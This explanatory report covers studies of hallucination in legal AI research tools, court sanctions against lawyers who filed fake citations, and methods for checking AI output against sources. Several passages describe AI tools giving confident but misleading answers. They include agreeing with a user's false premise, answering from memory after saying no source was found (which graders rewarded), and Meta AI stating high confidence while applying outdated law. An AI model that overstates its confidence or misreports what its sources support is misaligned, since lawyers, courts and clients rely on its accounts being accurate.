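Answers that were both correct and grounded counted as accurate. Incorrect answers and misgrounded ones like the *Miranda* example counted as hallucinated. Refusals and answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader, who hadn't seen the original grades, agreed with 85.4% of them in a sample of 48 answers.

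| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | 175 words |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on LLRX, a website for law librarians. Retrieval therefore seems to reduce hallucinations a good deal, but none of the tools had a rate close to zero.

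Ask Practical Law AI had a low hallucination rate mainly because it gave few usable answers. Among answers that were either accurate or hallucinated, about 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI.

Westlaw's answers were longer, so they had more room for errors. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at its error rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination (1 − 0.83^(350/219)). On this rough estimate, length explains about half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

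Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose hard questions, so these figures don't estimate how often the tools fail in everyday work. The researchers wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem, and it clearly hadn't. They still considered the tools valuable as a first step in research.

### How retrieval goes wrong

The tools display the documents they retrieved, so Magesh and colleagues could compare each answer with its documents and work out the likely causes of its errors. The table shows how many of each tool's hallucinated answers involved each cause. Some answers had more than one cause.

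| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI, so its percentages refer to a larger number of hallucinated answers. Per 100 questions, poor searches contributed to about 8 hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 7 from Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed to about 5 and 20. Westlaw found suitable documents about as reliably as Lexis+ AI, but its model was much more likely to misread them. A better language model could fix many of those errors, but poor searches need a different fix.

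A search can fail because it matches words rather than legal ideas. When the researchers asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI relied on a source that defined "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal crash, and Ask Practical Law AI retrieved documents about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would have recognized that the question was about negligence and searched for that.

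Even with the right document, a model can misstate what the court decided. Westlaw's tool wrote that under *Robers v. United States*, a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money. The US Supreme Court had held the opposite. The tool also wrote that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

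A tool can also rely on an overruled case because a later one describes it, as Lexis+ AI did with *Casey*. In another answer, it wrote that police may search a car for identification if the driver has none, relying on a California case called *Arturo D.* It cited *People v. Lopez*, which is the case that overruled *Arturo D.*

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out cases that Westlaw has marked as no longer good law. If so, a filter meant to prevent bad citations also removes the reader's best clue that the statement is wrong.

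A tool can also make a true statement and cite a source that doesn't support it. If the search returns irrelevant documents but the model learned the answer in training, it may give that answer and cite one of the documents anyway.

Few of the tools' errors in the Stanford study came from agreeing with a user's mistaken premise, which LLRX describes as one of the most dangerous patterns. The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. For example, when a question assumed the wrong time limit for a type of lawsuit, Lexis+ AI corrected it and cited the amended statute. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer most questions of this type.

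### A real case that doesn't support the claim

Most quick checks would miss one of Westlaw's errors. The tool wrote that in *Bragg v. Linden Research*, "the court recognized participants' full intellectual property protection" for digital content they had created or owned in Second Life, an online virtual world. It cited the case as 487 F. Supp. 2d 593, from 2007.

A lawyer who looks up the reference will find a real decision by a federal district court, with the exact words "full intellectual property protection" on page 595. But the sentence there begins "Linden announced that it would recognize participants' full intellectual property protection". Linden, the company behind Second Life, was the defendant. The court was describing the company's announcement and took no position on what rights the participants had.

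Unlike a court's ruling, a company's announcement doesn't make law that later courts may follow. A lawyer who trusted the answer would wrongly tell a client or a judge that a court had recognized these rights.

Software that confirms the case exists and contains the quoted words would pass this citation. A citator wouldn't help either, because it doesn't show whose position a particular sentence describes. To catch the error, the lawyer has to read the whole sentence and know that Linden is a party to the case. That is quick for one citation, but nothing in the answer marks this one as suspect, so the lawyer has to check every citation the same way.

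### The vendors' response

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Critics objected that this compared LexisNexis's general research tool with a much narrower product, according to the legal technology blog LawSites (2024). Thomson Reuters said that Ask Practical Law AI was not intended for research into cases and statutes.

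Greg Lambert, who manages knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, showed that the choice of product mattered. The researchers had asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the Supreme Court decision that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. She hadn't dissented, but the tool answered as if she had and added more false information. Lambert put the same question to the Westlaw tool, which corrected the mistake. The executive's "nearly zero" had also referred to the Westlaw tool, and in context he meant made-up cases and statutes.

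The objection was fair. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, which produced about twice as many accurate answers as Ask Practical Law AI but also about twice as many hallucinated ones.

Jeffrey Pfeifer, the chief product officer of LexisNexis's legal business, told LawSites the company's analysis had found a much lower rate of hallucination. He also said the researchers used a wider definition of hallucination, which could explain the difference.

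Pfeifer pointed out that Lexis+ AI shows a citation without a link when it can't validate the case, which helps lawyers spot citations that may not exist. He added that an upgrade in late April 2024, just after the tests, had addressed many of the problems. That may well be true, but the study didn't test the upgraded version.

### A trial with a reasoning model

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that, unlike the Stanford study, included a reasoning model. The trial used o1-preview, the OpenAI model that outperformed physicians on emergency cases, and Vincent AI, vLex's legal research tool, which uses retrieval. It ran in October and early November 2024, according to its registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*.

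The participants were 127 law students in Michigan and Minnesota. According to the alumni magazine Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), each completed six assignments, such as writing a legal memo or an email to a client. They did two with o1-preview, two with Vincent AI and two without AI, in random combinations.

The figures for quality and time below come from LawSites (2025), which covered the first version of the paper. The hallucination count for work without AI comes from vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release that quotes the paper.

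| | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of six tasks | – | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | – | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Both tools made the students' work clearer, better organized and more professional. Unlike Vincent AI, the reasoning model also improved the legal analysis in three of the six assignments. Neither tool improved the quality of a non-disclosure agreement, the only assignment that involved drafting a contract.

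The evidence on accuracy was mixed. o1-preview made the students' work more accurate when they had to analyze a single document supplied with the assignment, a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit). The model could read everything it needed for that task. Legal research also requires knowing which cases exist, and a model can't discover a case it doesn't know by reasoning alone.

The difference in hallucinations between o1-preview and no AI could be due to chance. If a hallucination had been equally likely in both conditions, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12% of the time. Vincent AI and no AI differed by a single hallucination, so vLex had little basis for announcing that its tool hallucinates "even less than human researchers". The published article makes the more careful claim that Vincent AI avoided introducing more hallucinations.

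The trial also can't show whether reasoning caused the extra errors. Unlike o1-preview, Vincent AI had a legal database, so the two differed in more than reasoning. The students could correct the AI's mistakes before handing in their work, so the 11 hallucinations are only the ones they missed.

Schwarcz and colleagues expect combining reasoning with retrieval to bring larger gains than either alone. That seems likely, because reasoning errors contributed to most of Westlaw's hallucinated answers in the Stanford study. Retrieval could also help a reasoning model account for recent changes in the law. LLRX describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about deferring to government agencies, on law school exams. The Supreme Court had overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended.

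In a later trial, Schwarcz and others gave newer AI tools to about 100 law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%, and using it early didn't reduce the students' later understanding of the legal principles.

### The Vals comparison with lawyers

In October 2025 the evaluation company Vals AI published *VLAIR*, a test that compared AI tools with practicing lawyers. American law firms supplied 200 legal research questions with reference answers. In July 2025 Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and to three legal research tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at an American firm answered the same questions within two weeks, using any resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

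Accuracy made up 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal tools scored 78–81% and ChatGPT 80%. The lawyers scored 71%, according to a press release about Alexi on Business Wire.

The accuracy scores are average marks, so they do not show what share of answers contained errors, though LLRX takes them to mean about one in five. Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with two points contains an error or leaves something out. Ten answers would average 80% if eight got three points and two got none, but also if four got three points and six got two. The true share of flawed answers could therefore be well above one in five.

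The averages also don't show that the lawyers got fewer scores of zero than the AI products. The lawyers' answers tended to be short and correct but incomplete. On whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organizations, the AI products scored 80–100% for explaining the exceptions in detail, and the lawyers scored 18%. Some of the AI products' advantage therefore came from thoroughness.

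Lawyers did better where a question depended on professional context. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers understood that this meant selling securities and scored 100%. The AI products treated it as a real estate question or cited the wrong provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%.

ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools, probably because it could search the web. The legal tools scored six points higher for their sources, which is a reason to pay for a legal database if the lawyer needs to cite the answer. ChatGPT sometimes reported that it couldn't find a case or law and then answered from memory. Graders gave some of these answers partial credit, so this test also rewarded guessing.

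Vals AI did not report a hallucination rate for the test, so the results can't be compared directly with the Stanford study's. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders are missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores may therefore be better than those of a typical product. Vals AI also discloses that at least one of the companies it tested is a customer.

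### Newer products and tests

Most of these figures describe products that their makers have since replaced or changed. The 17% for Lexis+ AI is from a version that LexisNexis upgraded in April 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the Stanford study also predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. Vincent AI is now "Vincent by Clio", according to Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*. OpenAI has released several generations of reasoning models since o1-preview. The Vals results are more recent but also predate GPT-5.

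None of these numbers should be used to estimate how often a current product is wrong. The types of error are more likely to persist, since newer tools still have to find the right case, read it correctly and determine whether it still applies. A report on the legal industry from AI as Normal Technology argues that better models have not yet made legal products more reliable.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, August 2026) tested general chatbots, rather than legal research tools, on Indian contract law. ChatGPT was confidently wrong 6.7% of the time, Perplexity 15.0% and Meta AI 31.7%. All three had trouble with changes to statutes. Meta AI often applied the old rule, yet rated its confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average, so its stated confidence gave users almost no warning.

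Results from the United States may not hold in other countries. LLRX cites a study that gave 2024 models the same legal scenarios for different cities and found hallucination rates of 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Models were probably trained on far more American than Australian law, and a tool can retrieve only the documents in its database.

John and colleagues also surveyed 380 Indian law students about how carefully they check AI output. Students who had come across several made-up citations rated their checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never come across one. The researchers suggest that students start checking after a bad experience. But students who check more carefully will also find more made-up citations, so some of those who reported none may have missed them.

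## False citations in court filings

A lawyer who finds an AI tool's mistake before filing can correct it. If nobody checks, the mistake reaches the court, and the opposing lawyers or the judge may be the first to notice it.

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York, made the problem famous. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies of them, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The phrase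 "existing law" comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal arguments.

In June 2025 the High Court in London ruled on two cases of false citations together in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his own client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, and that the duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research. Penalties could range from public criticism to contempt of court proceedings or a referral to the police.

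### A correction that kept the errors

By 2026 no lawyer could plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk, yet that year a court sanctioned Richard Rollo, a partner who chaired the AI subcommittee at Richards, Layton & Finger in Delaware. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Rollo was also leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He used it to help draft and condense the arguments in a brief for *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, but he did not check them himself or look at them again after the review.

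According to the judge's order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Rollo's side filed the brief on January 22, and five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained made-up citations, quotations and statements of law. The next day, Rollo's side admitted using AI without verifying the citations, attributed the oversight to the paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.

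The corrected brief still contained the false statements of law, but without quotation marks. For example, it still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries (people such as company directors, who must act in others' interests) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the business they serve. *Perconti* is a real decision about using company money for personal benefit, but it doesn't contain that principle.

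After the defendants pointed this out, Rollo complained that they should have discussed the errors with him before telling the court. He insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. Will answered that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has given a court false citations. She also wrote that a lawyer cannot delegate the duty of checking to a paralegal, "much less" to an AI program.

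Rollo and the firm apologized in July and asked her not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. In November she ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. The court's rules normally make a firm share responsibility for its partners' violations, but she did not hold this one responsible. Its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had taken its AI ethics training. She saw no point in ordering Rollo to take a course, since he had already completed several and led the firm's own training.

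The firm had a policy and a training program, and two people besides Rollo had worked on the citations. But nobody corrected the brief by comparing its claims with the cases, either before filing or after the defendants identified the errors. Rollo's side had won the fee dispute in February, so the false citations did not cause his clients to lose the case.

Other lawyers have responded similarly. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, in which the lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. The court called this a cover-up, and the penalties and fees came to more than $110,000. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer called nonexistent cases formatting errors while citing more of them. The appeal papers contained 23 fake citations.

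### Invented cases on both sides

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case in Mississippi, lawyers for both sides cited invented cases. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted the filings and a local lawyer whose signature also appeared on them. An out-of-state lawyer can appear in that court only with a local lawyer, who remains responsible for the conduct of the case.

According to its June 2026 sanctions order in *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi could not find six of the cases cited in the briefs, four from the city's lawyers and two from Withers's. The court ordered all four lawyers to supply copies and explain themselves, and they admitted that the cases came from unverified AI output. Apparently neither side had noticed the other's fake cases, although each had good reason to look for weaknesses in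 the other's arguments.

| Lawyer | Part in the filings | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, for Withers | Drafted with an AI program called First Drafts | $2,500, two-year ban from the court, AI ethics course |
| Ridgeway, local counsel for Withers | Discussed the drafts with Wilson but did not check the citations | $1,000, removal from the case |
| Williams, for the city | Did the research with AI software | $3,500, two-year ban from the court |
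| McClinton, local counsel for the city | Had let Williams add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read | $1,000, removal from the case |

Wilson said she hadn't known that AI could invent cases, and the court did not believe her. She had apologized at a hearing in January 2026. Two months later, in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, she filed two more documents containing AI-invented cases and statutes. The court sanctioned her in April.

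Williams's software was designed for the states where her firm usually worked, which didn't include Mississippi. Her firm's policy also required lawyers to verify the output. She pointed out that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. The court gave her no credit for this, quoting another judge who had called such a result a "stroke of pure luck". The court seems right, because a lawyer who hasn't read any authority for a rule has no good grounds for telling a court that it is the law.

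The two local lawyers did not know that their colleagues had used AI. The court accepted that they had acted carelessly rather than in bad faith, but it still removed them and referred all four lawyers to disciplinary bodies. The court also canceled a trial planned for March, and the clients on both sides then had 60 days to find new lawyers.

### Signing a colleague's work

Courts disagree about how severely to treat a lawyer who signs a colleague's unchecked work. In another Delaware case, a federal magistrate judge found in November 2026 that three lawyers broke professional conduct rules with a brief that contained AI-generated authorities. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors.

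McClinton had also taken responsibility, and he hadn't received the city's filings before they went to the court. The Mississippi court still fined him and removed him from the case. In the patent case *Lexos v. Overstock*, the US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who had signed the filings had violated Rule 11. It released one from further sanctions and penalized the other four according to their roles.

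Promptly admitting the problem will probably help a lawyer. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500. Vaquill quotes the court as writing that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lesser sanction. In June the Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court wrote that they might have fared better if they had disclosed their use of AI and apologized when they first corrected the errors.

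A false explanation can be worse than the original mistake. Brinsa describes a federal government lawyer who explained made-up quotations by saying he had filed a draft by accident, without mentioning that he had used AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candor.

Some lawyers report their own errors. Choe-Groves describes a patent case, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, in which the plaintiff's lawyer told the court that his use of AI had introduced mistakes into a joint brief. The judge still ordered him to explain why she should not sanction him.

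### Invented cases and misdescribed cases

A database search is usually enough to expose an invented case, which is why Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, calls *Mata* "the easy case." The results still need careful reading. Sanctions orders often list the fake cases by name, as the Mississippi order does, so a text search for a fake case may return such an order.

Somebody had to read *Perconti* to find that it doesn't support the claim, because a search would not have exposed the error. The same was true of the Westlaw tool's error about *Bragg v. Linden Research*.

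Errors that are harder to detect may be becoming more common in court filings. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit's observation in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. One would expect this as search tools improve and lawyers learn to confirm that a case exists, because that check catches invented cases but not false descriptions of real ones.

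Opposing lawyers and judges find invented cases more easily than misdescribed ones, so court decisions probably give a distorted picture of the errors that AI tools make. In an analysis of court decisions up to December 2025, Social Science Space found that invented citations were the most common type of error, ahead of misrepresented precedents and false quotations. By contrast, an audit of AI-generated academic references classified only 6% of the false ones as complete fabrications. Differences between legal and academic citations may explain this gap, but it could also mean that many misdescribed cases go unnoticed.

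### Charlotin's database

Those decisions come from the database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. In November 2026, it contained 2,334 cases from around the world, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

To qualify for Charlotin's database, a decision must discuss the use of AI more than in passing, and the court must have found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't enough. Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he calls a judgment call. The database doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court.

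An entry doesn't necessarily mean the court punished anyone, since some decisions contain only a warning or an order to explain. Most entries don't involve lawyers. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted on October 12, 2026, 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Of the entries involving lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction. Where an entry gave an amount of money, the median was $3,000.

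The error rate is unknown because nobody knows how many filings are AI-assisted or how many cases involve false citations. The database includes only errors that a court wrote about, so it omits false citations that nobody caught and those that a lawyer corrected without a ruling.

The number of AI-assisted filings is just as uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate it from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. An AI detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. After calibrating their detectors on filings with known hallucinations, the researchers found signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined in 2026, up from almost none in 2022. The estimate is useful but covers only one type of document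 in one county.

Without these numbers, it is unclear whether the error rate is rising or falling. If the database gained 400 cases one year and 600 the next while AI-assisted filings tripled, the share of those filings with a recorded error would have halved. The true error rate would have fallen by three quarters if courts had also become twice as good at catching errors, but it might have risen if they had become worse at it.

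The database can't show which models make the most errors either. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 466 list the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". About 57 of the rest mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, but that may reflect how many lawyers use them. Roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. Even an entry that names ChatGPT may not identify the model behind it, so the database can't be used to compare reasoning models with others.

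Charlotin doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. He may well be right, although court decisions come months after the filings they discuss. The Mississippi lawyers filed their briefs in late 2025, and the court sanctioned them in June 2026. Charlotin may also find more decisions from recent months. Entries for American lawyers still rose, from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 by mid-October 2026.

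Counts for Britain are smaller. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that journalists searching published judgments found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

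In one of the British examples, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep and secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. A citation check would not have caught the problem, because the statement was supposed to be the witness's own account.

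### Errors in judges' orders

Judges have issued orders with false citations too. TechNewsWorld reports that two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, withdrew AI-assisted opinions in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out hallucinated citations. The judges later told a US senator that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity. Both drafts had gone out before the usual review.

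Much as in *Leiske*, a junior person or a tool produced text and the person responsible for it did not check it. But a false statement in an order can do more damage than one in a brief, because the order takes effect unless somebody challenges it, and other lawyers may cite it as law. The parties' lawyers are well placed to find such errors, since they know the case and the losing side has a strong reason to read the order closely. People without a lawyer are less likely to notice them.

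### Duties to check

The main American guidance for lawyers on generative AI is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association published in July 2024. As Vaquill quotes the opinion, law firm managers "must establish clear policies" on using the technology. Under the opinion, how much checking is needed "will necessarily depend" on the tool and the task.

That flexibility makes sense for tasks like brainstorming, but courts have allowed much less of it for citations in filings. The Mississippi court quoted an earlier ruling that the duty under Rule 11 "cannot be outsourced to technology or delegated to co-counsel". Using a specialist legal product doesn't remove the duty either. In April 2026, after a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, wrote that the risk remains even when "trusted legal technology providers" sponsor the tool.

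Many courts have added their own requirements. TechNewsWorld quotes an estimate that more than 300 federal judges have adopted standing orders or local rules on AI in filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Florida's court rules were changed to require filers to verify that the authorities they identify "exist and are accurately cited".

A court can also impose a requirement on one party. In April 2025 Will, the judge in *Leiske*, dealt with a motion in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* by a man representing himself (Will, 2025). The motion contained several incorrect citations, including some to real authorities that didn't support his claims. She ordered him to attach a sworn statement to any later filing prepared with AI, naming the tool, identifying the passages it had helped to write, and confirming that a human had reviewed them for accuracy. The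 review had to establish that each authority "stands for the cited proposition", not just that it existed.

### Whether courts need new rules

Some lawyers think the existing rules are enough. Currier, who runs a copyright blog, shared a Law Journal editorial about Opinion 512. The editorial's title described the technology as "New Wine in Old Bottles". The Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers throughout its region to certify their use of AI, but decided against it.

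The 2026 cases give this view a good deal of support. The courts in *Leiske*, *Withers* and *Lexos* relied on Rule 11 or its Delaware equivalent, and the Mississippi court also used its general power to punish abuse of the judicial process. None needed a special AI rule to act against a lawyer who had cited a fake case.

A duty to disclose AI use also fails when the person signing doesn't know AI was used, as with the two local lawyers in Mississippi. An English prosecutor may have been in a similar position. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report that she cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in 2026 after it appeared in an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". People may not think of an ordinary internet search as using AI.

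The best argument for new rules is that Rule 11 requires a "reasonable" inquiry without saying what that includes. A new rule could require someone to open each cited case and confirm that it supports the claim. This would especially help people representing themselves, who account for most of the American cases and may never have heard of Rule 11. A disclosure like the one Will ordered also shows the judge and the other side which passages to read most carefully. It would also record which tools produce false citations, information that Charlotin's database mostly lacks.

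Florida's wording has the advantage of applying even to a lawyer who did not know that a colleague had used AI, because it concerns the authorities rather than the technology. But a lawyer might read "accurately cited" as covering only the name, date and page number, and *Perconti* would pass that test. Will's wording is better on this point because it explicitly covers what the case stands for.

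A certification is useful only if someone has done the checking it describes. The Mississippi lawyers' signatures already certified that existing law supported their arguments, yet one of the lawyers had let a colleague sign for him without reading the documents. He could have let her sign a second certificate the same way. A form that required the name of the person who had read each case would be harder to sign without thinking, but it would add work to every filing, including those with no errors.

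## Independent checking: methods, limits and cost

A doctor's or lawyer's signature protects a patient or client only if somebody has checked the text against its sources, and reading the text closely is a poor substitute for that check. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models the same legal questions and found that the models whose answers seemed most relevant tended to be less correct. Only about half of the legal provisions the models cited were the right ones.

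### The steps of a check

The checker starts by splitting the text into separate claims, because one part of a sentence can be false when the rest is true. For example, "Doctors intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock" makes one claim about what the doctors did and another about why.

Next, the checker opens the source for each claim. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026), an article on health misinformation, lists three things to check: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. Some products now do well at citing sources that exist. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, gave for 150 prompts. They confirmed none as fabricated, but they did not test whether the sources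 supported the tool's claims.

In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* (2026), two reviewers separately graded how well each source supported the claims attributed to it, then settled their disagreements. Support was full if the source directly backed the statement, and partial if it covered only the broader topic or backed only some of the claims. A separate grade for partial support is useful because a misdescribed source is often about the right subject.

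The checker must then decide whether each source applies to this patient, or to this court on this date, and whether the conclusion follows from all the sources together. To find omissions, the checker must start from the patient's record or the current law rather than the draft. Somebody should also write down who compared which claim with which source. In *Leiske*, such a record would have shown whether anyone had opened *Perconti* before the brief went to the court.

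### Two worked examples

Suppose an AI system writes this recommendation: "This 78-year-old woman has an uncomplicated bladder infection and no drug allergies. The guideline recommends nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice daily for five days. It is therefore suitable for her."

Suppose another system writes this paragraph for a brief in a US federal court: "A court must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Chevron v. NRDC*, 467 U.S. 837, 844 (1984). The agency's reading is reasonable, so the court should uphold it."

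| Step | Clinical recommendation | Legal paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims | Age, diagnosis, allergies, drug, dose, length of treatment, suitability | The case, the rule, the page, the reasonableness of the agency's reading, the conclusion |
| Open each source | The patient's record and the guideline both exist | *Chevron* is a real Supreme Court decision |
| Compare it with the claim | The record and guideline match the draft | The rule is on page 844 |
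| Check that it applies | The guideline excludes patients with poor kidney function, and hers is about a quarter of normal | The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* |
| Check the inference | The drug is unsuitable for her | The court must now interpret the statute itself |
| Look for omissions | The draft leaves out the kidney test | The draft leaves out *Loper Bright*, and any older decision that upheld the same regulation and is still a precedent |
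| Record the check | A pharmacist signs for the guideline and a doctor for the record | A named lawyer signs for each authority |

Both drafts pass the easiest checks. A citator would flag *Chevron* for the lawyer, but nothing in the clinical draft points to the patient's kidneys, so the checker has to know that kidney function matters for this drug and look up the patient's result.

### Comparing claims with retrieved text

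Software can do part of the checking. Wu and colleagues used a tool called SourceCheckup to compare medical answers, statement by statement, with the sources the answers cited. In their 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, GPT-4 did the comparison and agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

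The researchers ran the tool on more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources, far more than doctors could have read. An 88% agreement rate is good enough to estimate how often a product's citations fail. It is less reassuring for a single treatment plan, because the tool would disagree with the doctors about two or three statements in a plan of 20.

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) similarly checks new text against a patient's record. The program splits both into short statements. For each statement in the new text, it retrieves up to 50 related statements from the record. A language model then labels the new statement "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and gives a reason.

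In one summary, a model wrote that doctors had intubated a patient because of worsening septic shock, but the nurses' notes showed that they had intubated him for a procedure. VeriFact retrieved those notes and labelled the claim "not supported". A doctor reading only the summary would have had little reason to doubt the claim, because septic shock is a common reason for intubation.

Chung and colleagues tested the VeriFact program on hospital summaries for 100 patients, and three clinicians judged each of 13,290 statements. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact's best versions matched the clinicians' final verdict for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of shorter claims. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of the sentences and 88.5% of the claims.

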